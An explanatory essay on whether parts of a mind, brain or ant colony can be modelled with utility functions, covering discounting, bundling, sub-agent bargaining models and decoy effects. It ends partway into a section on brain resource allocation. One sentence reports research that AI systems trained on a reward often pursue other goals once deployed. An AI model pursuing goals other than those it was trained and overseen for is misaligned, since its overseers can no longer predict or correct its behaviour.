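# Utility functions for parts of a mind or a biological collective

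## What a utility function is and who is usually given one

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists and decision theorists mostly use utility functions to describe people, and ordinarily give each person one. Some economists, biologists and philosophers also give them to parts, such as a motive within a person, a group of neurons, a gene, a cell or a single worker in an ant colony. "Part" here means any component of an organism, colony or computational system, whether or not anyone credits it with goals. The whole is the organism, person, colony or machine that the parts belong to. A sub-agent is a part modeled as having its own utility function.

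An ordinary case shows the appeal of sub-agents. A woman decides at breakfast that she will work in the evening, but at eight o'clock she turns on the television and watches until bedtime. She preferred work to television at breakfast and had the opposite preference by eight. Her preferences could have changed during the day, or the two preferences could belong to different sub-agents.

One such evening looks like a change in her preferences. If she wakes the next day wanting to work and again ends up watching television, her preferences seem to be alternating. Perhaps nothing changed, and she always preferred working while fresh to watching television, and watching television to working while tired. Perhaps she gives more weight to pleasures that are close in time, so her ranking flips as the evening approaches (a preference reversal). Or perhaps seeing the screen made her want to watch.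 *Decision Utility, Incentive Salience, and Cue-Triggered "Wanting"* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2009) describes how a sight, sound or scent that a person associates with a past reward can trigger a sudden urge to pursue it.

Or perhaps she contained two choosers all along, each with constant preferences, and control passed from one to the other. According to the neuroscientist Glimcher, in *Efficiently irrational* (2022), this was until recently the standard explanation of inconsistent human choice. On this view, each chooser, or module, might be perfectly consistent alone, and the inconsistency comes from switching between them. Glimcher rejects this explanation because, he says, searches for the competing modules have repeatedly found a single representation of value in the brain.

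Under these answers, the woman has either one utility function that changes, one over more finely described options, one that includes delay, or two at once. Choosing among them requires a closer look at what a utility function records.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

To prefer one option to another is to consider it better, or more worth choosing. Decision theorists usually start from the relation "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them.

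A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. A utility function u represents her preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when she finds A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. If they are, one can rank the options from worst to best, giving tied options the same number and better options higher numbers. If she strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent her preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

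The usual argument that a rational person avoids such loops is the money pump. In Glimcher's version, a chooser prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. Starting with a pear, she pays a cent to swap it for an orange, another cent for an apple, and a third to get her pear back. The argument also assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) makes explicit, that however many trades she has made, she would still pay some sum for the next one. It is also not obvious that real people's preferences are transitive. Given a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still much prefer the first cup to the last.

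Completeness raises a different difficulty, because whether it holds depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness follows, since a chooser who must take one of two options will take one. If it is a judgment that one option is better, completeness can fail, since a person may have no judgment about, for instance, whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more live to sixty. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments. A cell makes no judgments, so a biologist who attributes preferences to it has to mean something closer to a disposition to choose.

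### Expected utility

The numbers so far record only order. If the woman at breakfast ranks work above television and television above housework, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Averaging such numbers is meaningless. A gamble with an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and one with an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average.

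We can measure how far apart her options are by asking her about gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. We offer her a choice between television for certain and a lottery that gives her an evening of work with probability p and an evening of housework otherwise. We then raise p until she is indifferent between the two, which might happen at 0.6. Television's utility then equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the utility of each prize times its probability, added up over the prizes. If we set the utility of housework at 0 and that of work at 1, television gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

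The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With housework at 10 and work at 60, television would get 40, and the new numbers would predict the same choices among the same lotteries. Each new number is 50 times the old one, plus 10. In general, if the expected value of u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does the expected value of au + b for any positive a and any b, and that of no other function does. Rescaling doesn't change the ratios of differences, so on either scale the gap between work and television is two-thirds of the gap between television and housework.

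Suppose that at eight o'clock in the evening television gets 1, work 0.3 and housework 0. Television now leads work by 0.7, whereas at breakfast work led television by only 0.4. This doesn't show that the evening desire is stronger, because multiplying all the breakfast numbers by ten would describe her breakfast preferences equally well. Comparisons between two people, or between two sub-agents, need a further assumption.

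Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if and only if they meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that for any A, B and C ranked from worst to best, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people reject this when A is death and C is ten dollars, but the same people would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.

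People regularly break independence. In a version of a problem that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which one ticket pays nothing, thirty-three pay $2,500 and sixty-six pay $2,400. When those sixty-six tickets pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch, preferring thirty-three tickets that pay $2,500 to thirty-four that pay $2,400. Because the change is the same in both options, no expected-utility function fits both choices. Giving such a function to a whole person is therefore already an idealisation, as it would be for a sub-agent that met the conditions only roughly.

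The theorem also doesn't require the chooser to be a person or to calculate anything. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a chooser whose preferences meet the four conditions as behaving "as if" it were maximising the expectation of some function.

### Four meanings of "utility"

"Utility" has at least four meanings in the literature on parts of a mind or a biological collective, and two of them have long competed within economics. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the person feels. Jeremy Bentham used the word for experienced utility, but modern economists use it for decision utility, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices.

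An example from that paper shows the difference. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters. The right-hand one works normally, and the left-hand one gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal utility if utility summarizes his choices, but not if it measures what he feels.

A reward signal is a quantity inside a learning system that strengthens whatever behaviour preceded it. The shock hurts the man without weakening his habit of reaching left, so a painful event need not affect learning. Reproductive fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave, differs from both reward and pain. If the painless toaster also gives off a fume that lowers the man's fertility, the left-hand toaster ranks worse by feeling, better by fitness and equal by choice.

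People without amnesia can also choose in ways that don't match what they felt. Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a random half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended, which was uncomfortable but, for many patients, milder than what came before. Those patients had more discomfort in total, yet they rated the whole procedure as less bad. They only gave ratings, but Kahneman and colleagues report from other experiments that people choosing which episode to repeat generally pick the one they remember most favourably.

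They also point out that natural selection raises overall fitness and need not produce organisms that maximise pleasure over time. Rats given repeated shocks show fear that depends on the intensity of the shocks, not their duration. An agent's choices may also fail to maximise its reward signal. Levine notes that an AI system trained to maximise a reward function often does not adopt that function as its goal once in use, especially when its new circumstances differ from those of training.

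All four quantities at least exist for a whole person, but a part often lacks some of them. A gene leaves more or fewer copies of itself but doesn't feel or learn. A group of neurons may carry a reward signal but have no offspring. The claim that a part maximises its utility can't be tested until someone specifies what "utility" means.

### From the feeling consumer to revealed preference

Economists first treated utility as a feeling. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons described the economic agent as a consumer who ranked goods by the sensations they gave him and tried to get as much satisfaction as his budget allowed. Don Ross, a philosopher of economics, notes in *The Economic Agent* (2012), his history and defence of the concept, that Jevons's agent was only the aspect of a person concerned with "lower", mostly material wants. Jevons did not think that anyone should put those wants first.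 Still, each human body had exactly one such agent, and its utility came from consumption within that body.

Vilfredo Pareto then argued that since nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen dropped measured pleasure from the theory, but their rankings were still evaluations in somebody's mind. Paul Samuelson tried to remove the mind as well. In 1938 he proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice. In this approach, which became known as revealed preference, preferences describe consistent choice and imply nothing about inner feelings or computations.

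Economists test consistency with the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X when both are available. A polite guest fails this test if she takes an apple when offered an apple, an orange or nothing, but takes nothing when offered only the last apple or nothing. Her choices become consistent if the second option is described as "taking the last apple", but an observer who can redescribe options without limit can make any behaviour count as consistent. Critics of revealed preference, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, object that choices alone cannot determine what someone prefers, because choices also depend on beliefs. A student choosing a degree course, for example, is acting on a guess about where it leads. Defenders reply that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined.

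Once utility no longer referred to sensations, economists no longer had a reason to assign exactly one agent to each body. Samuelson's mathematics of 1947 started from the total demand for goods and, on Ross's reading, had no role for an individual agent. In the textbook theory that followed, an agent is only a "reference point" to which the economist attaches a utility function. That definition doesn't require the agent to be a human being, and economists also attach utility functions to firms, households and whole countries.

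Yet the assumption of one agent per organism survived as the informal picture behind the mathematics. Ross attributes this partly to game theorists, who explained their models in terms of players' beliefs and conjectures. He adds that economists who advise on policy care about welfare, and most people care about the welfare of particular people. He also blames the Cold War, when talk of individuals was used to defend markets against collectivism, though he concedes that nobody can rigorously demonstrate this. Ross wants economists to give up the assumption, and his history is partisan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives more weight to continuity, saying that most economists never followed Samuelson in removing the mind from the theory and that Samuelson himself may have retreated later. If that is right, economists kept treating the whole person as the agent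 partly because they still thought of preferences as mental states, which most obviously belong to a person.

Writers who ask whether a part can have a utility function have given five main answers. On one view, an agent is whatever chooses consistently, so a motive or a brain process can qualify on the same terms as a person. On another, a part's goal is its design objective, the quantity it was built, trained or naturally selected to increase within a larger system. Many evolutionary biologists hold that a part's goal is its own reproduction, in some versions counting its effects on relatives (inclusive fitness). Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett hold that a part's goal is whichever one best predicts its behavior when an observer treats it as having beliefs and goals. Opponents of all four views hold that only the whole organism has a utility function and that its parts merely do jobs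 for it.

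## The view that an agent is whatever chooses consistently

If an agent is only a reference point for a utility function, the definition leaves open what kind of thing can be one. Most economists picture a person, but Ross takes the definition literally and counts anything as an agent for as long as its behaviour fits a utility function. Whether a particular person is an agent is then a question of fact, as it is for a starfish, a firm or a craving, and Ross thinks people fit utility functions rather badly.

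### Why a person may be a poor example of an agent

Ross counts a starfish as a perfectly good agent even though it has no brain. It pursues prey and flees predators because natural selection has fitted its movements to the situations it meets. A large firm can work in a similar way. Its branch offices may together raise profits whenever demand shifts, even though no employee or computer has worked out the best response. Ross's test is whether something's behaviour changes consistently as some things become scarcer, and so harder to obtain, relative to others. A stone fails this test because it stays where it is regardless of such changes.

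Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, treats insects as good prototypes of an agent. An insect doesn't seem to reverse its preferences during its life, so one utility function can describe the whole animal throughout. But on Ross's reading, decades of experiments in behavioural economics show that a human being fits any one utility function only for limited periods. He concludes that people are more like countries than like insects.

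General equilibrium theory, the mathematical account of how all the markets in an economy could clear at once, assumes that each participant can rank every possible state of the world and never changes that ranking. If a participant is identified by its utility function, it lasts only until that function changes, and then a new participant replaces it. The woman who prefers work at breakfast and television at eight o'clock would be two agents, one after the other, in the same body.

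If every reversal marks the arrival of a new agent, no behaviour could count against the theory, because anything that makes just one choice is bound to be consistent. Ross partly guards against this by allowing that an agent may contradict itself in limited, local ways, which utility theory has techniques for handling. When the contradictions run through all of a system's behaviour, he says, we should stop calling it an agent, because we could have no evidence that it was pursuing goals. This still leaves much to the modeller's judgment.

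One argument for treating people as the basic agents is that economists seem to work their way down to people when a larger agent's choices are inconsistent. If a household spends inconsistently, economists model the husband and wife separately. If a country's trade policy makes no sense as the choice of one agent, they look at the politicians and producer lobbies behind it. Ross regards this as the best argument against his view, but he doesn't think it proves much. It would prove more if economists treated a successful model whose agents are people as more authoritative than an equally successful model with other kinds of agents.

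He offers trade as a case where they don't. The "gravity model" predicts trade between two countries from their incomes, their populations and the distance between them. It predicted well for years, but economists did not accept it as a proper part of trade theory until they could derive it from rational behaviour. The derivation that satisfied many of them treats countries as the rational agents, and nobody insisted on deriving the countries' behaviour from that of firms or citizens.

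The example supports Ross's view of agents larger than a person, but it isn't evidence about agents smaller than a person. An economist could accept that countries are agents while doubting that a craving is one. The case for smaller agents started from a particular kind of inconsistency.

### How a preference reverses with time

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. If she values one future reward twice as much as another today, she will still do so next week, when both are closer. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz pointed out that any other pattern of discounting makes preferences shift merely because time passes, and that a person who knows this about herself has to plan against her own later choices.

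Others described the conflict as between two selves. In 1980 Thomas Schelling wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves, "one who wants clean lungs and long life and ...". A year later Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the person into a far-sighted "planner" and a "doer" who wants gratification now.

Strotz had not said what shape the discount curve takes. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed a hyperbola, drawing on experiments in which animals divided their effort between two sources of reward. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the usual formula, which in short notation is

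V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth if it came at once, D is the delay, and k measures impatience.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and a woman can have 50 now or 100 in 1.5 days. The 50 is worth 50 to her and the 100 is worth 100/2.5, or 40, so she takes the 50. If we ask her five days earlier, the delays are 5 days and 6.5 days. The smaller reward is then worth 50/6, or 8.3, and the larger one 100/7.5, or 13.3, so she intends to wait. Her preference switches half a day before the smaller reward arrives, when both are worth 33.3.

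An exponential discounter might also value the delayed 100 at only 40. But she would value the larger reward at four-fifths of the smaller one however far in advance we asked her. She would be just as impatient at the moment of choice, but she would never have intended to wait.

Ainslie reviews a good deal of evidence that the hyperbola fits the choices of people and animals more closely than an exponential curve does. Pigeons, like people, switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both approach, and they will sometimes peck a key whose only effect is to keep them from being offered the tempting choice later. The switch can also happen when neither reward is close. Ainslie cites experiments in which people chose $50 in one year over $100 in three years, but often stopped choosing the $50 when the experimenters delayed both payments by another three years. This is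 hard to explain by the excitement of having a reward within reach, since even the earliest payment was a year away.

### Interests and bundling

Ainslie explains these reversals by dividing the person into interests, which are motives identified by the rewards they aim at. Our chooser has a short-range interest in the 50 and a long-range interest in the 100, and which one prevails depends on how far off the rewards are. Interests can also help or hinder one another. In Ross's example of a smoker trying to quit, going to the bar helps her interest in having a cigarette, because she is more likely to lapse there, and going jogging helps her interest in not smoking.

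A person can overcome a temptation, on Ainslie's account, by treating many similar choices as one. He calls this bundling. Suppose the woman will face the same choice four times, at five-day intervals, and is about to make the first one. These are the values of all the rewards as they look to her now:

| Choice | Smaller, sooner reward | Larger, later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.0 | 40.0 |
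| In 5 days | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| In 10 days | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| In 15 days | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Total, before rounding | 66.0 | 67.0 |

If she must choose the same way every time, she does better to wait. The smaller reward is worth 10 more to her in today's choice, but the larger rewards are worth about 11 more in total over the three later ones. With only three choices, the smaller rewards would have been worth more, at 62.9 against 61.3.

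Bundling would not help the exponential discounter who values the delayed 100 at 40. She values the four smaller rewards at 52.5 in total and the four larger ones at 42.0, the same ratio as before. Bundling helps a hyperbolic discounter because the hyperbola flattens out at long delays, so distant rewards keep enough of their value to add substantially to the total.

The woman has an even better option. She can take the 50 today and wait on the other three occasions, which is worth 77.0 to her now. So bundling can help only if something ties today's choice to the later ones.

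Ainslie thinks her prediction of her own behaviour ties them together. She doesn't know for certain what she will do next time, and today's choice is her best evidence. If she gives in today, she will expect to give in again, and will then have little reason to hold out. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain by cheating once but lose if cheating becomes the rule. Countries that refrain from using nuclear weapons may be in this position, since one use could lead to general nuclear war. A person's lapse does harm by making later restraint look futile, not because her future self wants to punish her.

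Suppose that if she waits today, she is sure to wait on the other three occasions, and that if she gives in today, there is some probability that she will give in on all three. Waiting is the better choice only if that probability is above about 91%. With ten choices in the series, the threshold falls to about 51%. A longer series makes self-control much easier, but she still has to believe that one lapse will probably lead to others.

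This would explain why clear rules are easier to keep. A drinker who has sworn off alcohol can't take a drink without noticing that she has broken her rule, but a dieter has to eat something and can nearly always find a reason why this meal is an exception. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5% of overweight dieters kept their weight down for long. The comparison fits his theory, but it is weak evidence because smoking, drinking and eating differ in so many other ways.

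Experiments support the arithmetic more directly. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello used an auction to find a small early payment that each undergraduate just preferred to a larger later one. The students then faced five such choices several days apart. Some made each choice as it came up. Others made all five at once, and many more of them took the larger payments. The result was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water. When the rats were nearly indifferent between the two amounts, they chose the larger, later one more often if a single choice fixed the next three trials.

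In both experiments, though, the experimenters tied the choices together. Outside the laboratory people have to do this for themselves, and the rat results don't show whether they can. Partway through *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie acknowledged that he had so far offered little support for this side of his account, only that hyperbolic curves predict a limited war among interests and that bundling choices had been seen to increase patience. The first point is a deduction from the theory.

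A simpler theory also predicts bundling. The economist David Laibson proposed that people discount exponentially but mark down every delayed reward by one extra factor. Suppose our chooser multiplies every delayed reward by 0.4 and otherwise hardly discounts. The 100 is still worth 40 to her today, but a bundle of two choices now favours waiting, by 80 to 70. Ainslie grants that a person with such a low underlying discount rate could benefit from bundling, but he objects that nobody starts out with one. Animals and young infants discount steeply, and so do adults when the reward is relief from boredom or from an unpleasant noise, so he thinks people learn to have a low rate. If he is right, Laibson's formula assumes the patience that a theory of self-control ought to explain. The bundling experiments alone don't distinguish between the two theories.

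Ainslie's theory makes it hard to give the whole person a utility function, because what she chooses depends on what she predicts she will choose, and the prediction depends in turn on the choice. Two people with the same tastes, facing the same rewards, could settle into different patterns, one abstaining and the other giving in. Ainslie accepts that we therefore can't use his theory to deduce a unique choice from a person's prior incentives.

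### How interests and groups of neurons get their utility functions

Neuroeconomists, who combine economics with brain science, have also divided people into smaller agents. These agents are groups of neurons, such as the system of cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Ross argues that Ainslie's interests are not groups of neurons.

An interest is identified by its object and lasts only as long as there is something to want, whereas a group of neurons is identified by its anatomy and function and persists whatever its owner wants. A man filling in his tax return has an interest in idly surfing the web. When he finishes the return, or a less obviously unproductive distraction catches his attention, that interest is gone, though all the neurons are still in his head. Ainslie's plainest example is an itch, which on his view is the same thing as the interest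 in scratching. Unless something is irritating the skin, an itch usually fades if one ignores it briefly.

The two kinds of part also get their utility functions in different ways. To find an interest's utility function, we look at what the whole person does and ask what goals would make sense of it. If she suffers through a day without cigarettes, which would be pointless if she were sure to relapse, her behaviour reveals a preference for not smoking. Psychologists call this the molar scale, at which they study the behaviour of a whole organism in its surroundings. Ross calls interests sub-personal because each has a narrow project that the person as a whole may not endorse, but they are still interests in things that people do.

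Neuroeconomists work at the "molecular" scale, which here means the workings inside the organism, not chemistry. They look for the calculation that a group of neurons performs when healthy, mostly by comparing mathematical models with brain images. The utility function is implicit in that calculation. One influential model of the dopamine system closely resembles a formula that traders use to price options.

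Ross suggests another way of finding a neural utility function. We could ask what the neurons' output would be if they optimised consistently and had the best possible statistical picture of their inputs, instead of reading the function off the calculation they actually perform. He says economists already treat firms this way, assigning a firm a utility function without describing how its managers reach decisions. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean did something similar for dopamine in 2008, starting from general conditions that the dopamine signal should satisfy and leaving aside how cells produce it.

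Suppose that a group of cells responds more strongly to juice than to water on nine trials out of ten, and that the exceptions come when its inputs are noisy. A description of the actual calculation would have to include those exceptions. Under Ross's proposal, we would instead say that the group ranks juice above water and that poor information causes the exceptions. This description is simpler, and it might let us compare disorders that look alike in behaviour but differ in their chemistry. But the proposal assumes consistency in order to find the utility function, so if we then call the cells an agent because they have a utility function, we have assumed what we meant to show. The idealised function is justified only if it predicts something that the description of the calculation doesn't. Ross himself says that economists should treat as an agent anything that gives them predictive leverage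 and fits with established models.

Under this proposal, a part's interests can also conflict with those of the person it belongs to. Ross suggests modelling addiction as a bargaining game between the dopamine system and a second system of cells that uses serotonin and inhibits impulses. The dopamine neurons maximise their utility by suppressing the serotonin circuits. If they suppress them too much, the person becomes addicted, which few people want.

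Ross and Spurrett (2005), in *Behavioral (pico)economics and the brain sciences*, think that particular brain regions may well estimate the value of rewards, but that interests are less likely to have their own locations in the brain. Ross also points out that one person's behaviour rarely fits a single discount curve. People tend to discount money less steeply than things they consume. Gambling addicts discount delayed rewards steeply, as other addicts do, but are unusually tolerant of risk. And people don't seem to discount future supplies of petrol or computer paper hyperbolically. This variety would be hard to explain if the curve belonged to a piece of brain tissue. Ross takes it to mean that the curves describe how people respond to rewards in different settings, which depends on their surroundings as well as their neurons.

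### Four ways to model a divided person

Ross groups economic models of inner conflict by how many agents they put inside a person and whether those agents exist at the same time.

In one family of models, a person contains several sub-agents at once, each with different goals. Ross suggests treating her behaviour as the outcome of Nash bargaining, in which the parties settle on the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. For example, one sub-agent's utility might be the number of cigarettes smoked in a day, up to 20, and another's might be the number not smoked. If both get nothing without an agreement, they settle on 10 cigarettes, because 10 × 10 is the largest product available. If the second sub-agent would get 6 without an agreement, they settle on 7. A firm and a union can find out what happens when talks fail, since one of them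 can call a strike or a lockout. It is much less clear what a breakdown would be inside a person, so the modeller has to stipulate it, and the answer depends on that choice.

A related family of models gives the sub-agents the same goals but different discount rates. The idea of consistent parts in an inconsistent whole works best here. Suppose a person has two exponential discounters as parts, a patient one that keeps 90% of a reward's value for each day of delay and an impatient one that keeps 10%. The patient one always prefers a reward of 100 to a reward of 50 that comes a day and a half earlier, and the impatient one always prefers the 50. If the person's valuation is the average of the two, her preference can reverse even though neither of theirs does. Five days before the 50 is available, it is worth 14.8 to her and the 100 is worth 25.2, so she intends to wait. When the 50 becomes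 available, it is worth 50 and the 100 is worth 44.3, so she takes the 50.

Many behavioural economists have assigned the two discounters to different regions of the brain. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, starts from a similar division between an impulsive system and an executive one. However, brain-imaging work by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher is evidence against separate neural discounters. The arithmetic still shows that consistent parts could produce an inconsistent person, but it does not establish whether people have such parts.

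In another family of models, each self is an agent that controls everything the person does for an interval that may last microseconds or hours, and then another takes over. An earlier self can affect how well a later one does and send it a signal. If a dieter eats a salad at lunch, the self that takes over at dinner has some evidence that the person keeps to diets. These models need no hypothesis about the brain. They also make the person an agent only now and then, as a country is when its successive governments happen to pursue a consistent policy. Ross puts Ainslie's theory in this family, but Ainslie describes it a little differently. He says that the planner and the doer are present at the same time, facing the same options, and he objects to models in which they take turns at absolute control.

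The last family of models keeps a single agent and treats temptation as something that happens to it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer define a temptation as an option that makes the agent worse off simply by being available. In their best-known model, each option has an ordinary value and a temptation value. The agent picks the option with the highest sum of the two and ends up with that sum minus the highest temptation value available. Suppose an evening of work has an ordinary value of 10 and a temptation value of 0, while television has 4 and 5. With no television in the house, the woman works and ends up with 10. With a television, she still works, because 10 is more than 9, but subtracting television's temptation value leaves her with 5. She would give up as much as 5 to have the television taken away. If its temptation value rises to 8, she watches it.

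Ross reports that models of this kind fit the data well, but he attributes some of their success to their flexibility, because the modeller decides what belongs to the agent and what counts as a disturbance from outside. Suppose a man spreads too much butter on his toast and also saves for years to buy a sports car. The modeller treats the butter as a temptation and the car as a preference. Ross thinks the only reason to divide things up this way is that it lets economists keep using their ordinary theory of the consumer. He considers that a respectable reason, though it gives us no grounds for thinking that the division exists in the person.

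Ross sees room for all of these approaches, and is doubtful mainly about the versions that equate each sub-agent with a region of the brain. He denies that there must be one correct way to divide a person into agents. An interest in smoking, a group of dopamine neurons and the self in charge at lunchtime could all have utility functions without fitting together into a single whole. This isn't a problem for someone who defines an agent by its consistency, but it means we may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which model is right.

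### The ants that chose worse than their colonies

Ross's prototype is an insect, but two studies of *Temnothorax*, a genus of tiny ants that readily move to new nests, suggest that a single ant chooses less consistently than her colony does. This is evidence against the idea that parts are generally more consistent than wholes.

These ants prefer nests with dark interiors and small entrances. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (2009), Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt gave colonies a choice between two nests, one darker and the other with a smaller entrance, so that neither was clearly better. They also tested the effect of adding a decoy, a third nest that resembled one of the two but was worse.

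Adding a decoy, a poorer version of one option, shouldn't change how a consistent chooser ranks the original options. Suppose half of a group of ants choose nest A over nest B, but 70% of similar ants choose A when a poorer version of A is also available. If the ants' rankings of A and B were fixed, the extra option could draw choices away from A but not towards it. People and many other animals do shift towards an option when a poorer version of it is added. The ant colonies tested with a decoy showed no detectable change in their preference between the two nests.

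Takao Sasaki and Pratt then compared individual ants with whole colonies in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011). Decoys changed the individual ants' preferences but again had no detectable effect on the colonies'. The colony result is weaker evidence than the ant result, because the experiment could have missed a small shift. Still, if the smallest agents were the most consistent, one would expect the opposite pattern.

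Edwards and Pratt think that the way a colony decides may protect it from decoys. Most ants searching for a nest visit only one site. An ant recruits nestmates sooner to a good site than to a poor one, and once enough ants have gathered at a site, the colony moves there. Hardly any ant has to compare two nests, so a decoy can distort few comparisons. A lone ant has to visit several nests and compare them herself.

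Ross can keep his definition of an agent, because it never required agents to be organisms. He can say that, in choosing a nest, the colony is an agent and the ant on her own is a worse one. The decoy effect is a bigger problem for his choice of insects as the prototype. He picked them because they don't seem to reverse their preferences over their lives, and a decoy causes a different kind of inconsistency, which doesn't require time to pass. But the agent he describes must also satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, and a chooser who takes A over B without the decoy and B over A with it violates that axiom.

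Ross could reply that this is one of the limited, local contradictions that his theory tolerates, which is reasonable if the ants are consistent in most other matters. He could also say that ants are social animals, so testing one away from her nestmates is unfair. This has some merit, since natural selection has probably done little to prepare ants for choosing a nest alone. But the reply is awkward for Ross because he recommends modelling the dopamine system in isolation from the rest of the brain, and if studying an ant alone is misleading, studying a group of neurons alone could also mislead.

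Ross's best reply draws on his account of people, in which whatever consistency they have comes largely from outside, not from consistent parts. Friends and family expect a person to behave in character and show their displeasure when she doesn't, and if she persistently spends more than she earns, a falling credit rating and eventually her bank manager will correct her. A colony's way of choosing a nest seems to do something similar for ants that are easily misled when they choose alone. Ross can therefore accept the ant results, provided he gives up any general claim that smaller agents are more consistent. The two discounters showed that consistent parts can form an inconsistent whole, and the ants show that the reverse can also happen, so each part would have to be tested separately.

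## The view that a part's goal is the objective its design gives it

A consistency test can show that some utility function describes a part, but not why the part has that function rather than another. One view explains this by what the part is for, and takes its utility function to measure its design objective. For a spam filter, that might be the share of junk mail it catches. The designer can also be natural selection, which has no intentions but favours some arrangements over others.

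One would expect parts with a single designer to agree. If natural selection shaped every circuit in a woman's brain because it helped her ancestors leave offspring, it is odd that she can spend an evening torn between work and television. The struggle takes time and effort, and she would seem better off with a brain that weighed her options and acted on the result.

### How one purpose can produce conflicting parts

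Livnat and Pippenger (2006) argue in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that natural selection need not remove internal conflict. They analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Conflict can therefore arise inside a collective even when selection acts only on the collective, so its presence doesn't show that selection has favoured some members against others.

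A simple invented example shows how limits can have this effect. Suppose an animal often finds food. Four times out of five, the place is safe and eating raises the animal's fitness by 4 points. Otherwise, a predator is nearby and eating lowers it by 10. Walking away leaves fitness unchanged. An animal that always eats gains an average of 1.2 points each time it finds food, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. An animal that eats only when it is safe gains an average of 3.2.

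Natural selection could build the more careful animal in two ways. It could give the animal one circuit that detects both food and signs of a predator, and then decides what to do. Or it could give the animal a feeding circuit that detects only food and always promotes eating it, and an alarm circuit that detects only predators, always promotes leaving, and can override the feeding circuit. The two animals behave identically. But if the single circuit needs extra nerve tissue, and keeping that tissue alive reduces the animal's gain by half a point per find, to 2.7, then the design with two simple circuits is better.

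The animal's circuits conflict whenever food and a predator appear together, which happens one in every five times it finds food. Making the feeding circuit more cautious would reduce the conflict. But because this circuit can't detect predators, it would also have to hold back from safe meals, leaving the animal worse off.

The example also shows why a model can give utility functions to the parts while judging the whole by fitness. Fitness determines which design wins, and it depends on the average result over everything the animal finds, so we can't infer from it which action the feeding circuit will favor when a predator is near. To represent that, we can give the feeding circuit a utility of 1 for eating the food and 0 for leaving it, and the alarm circuit a utility of 1 for escaping a predator and 0 for staying. With a predator nearby, the feeding circuit still ranks eating first, although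 the animal would lose 10 points by eating.

It is less clear that the feeding circuit should be called selfish, a word that Livnat and Pippenger put in quotation marks. We could equally say that the circuit aims at the animal's fitness but has no information about the predator. Since the alarm will overrule it when necessary, pushing for food every time is the most useful thing it can do for the animal. To tell the two descriptions apart, we would have to give the circuit information about the predator and see whether it kept pushing, but it has no input that could carry that information. In a case this simple, we can't tell from behavior whether the parts are rivals or share one goal and have different information.

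Livnat and Pippenger's result removes one reason for thinking that a well-designed brain would have no internal conflict, by showing that such conflict is possible. It doesn't establish that people's actual conflicts arose this way, which would depend on the human brain's limits and the disadvantages of the alternatives.

### Brain systems that compete for energy

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) presents a more detailed economic model of parts with separate objectives. It models how people do several things at once by treating the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among systems, each responsible for one task. A system is the population of neurons that a task recruits. The same neuron can belong to different systems for different tasks, so a system need not be a separate region of the brain.

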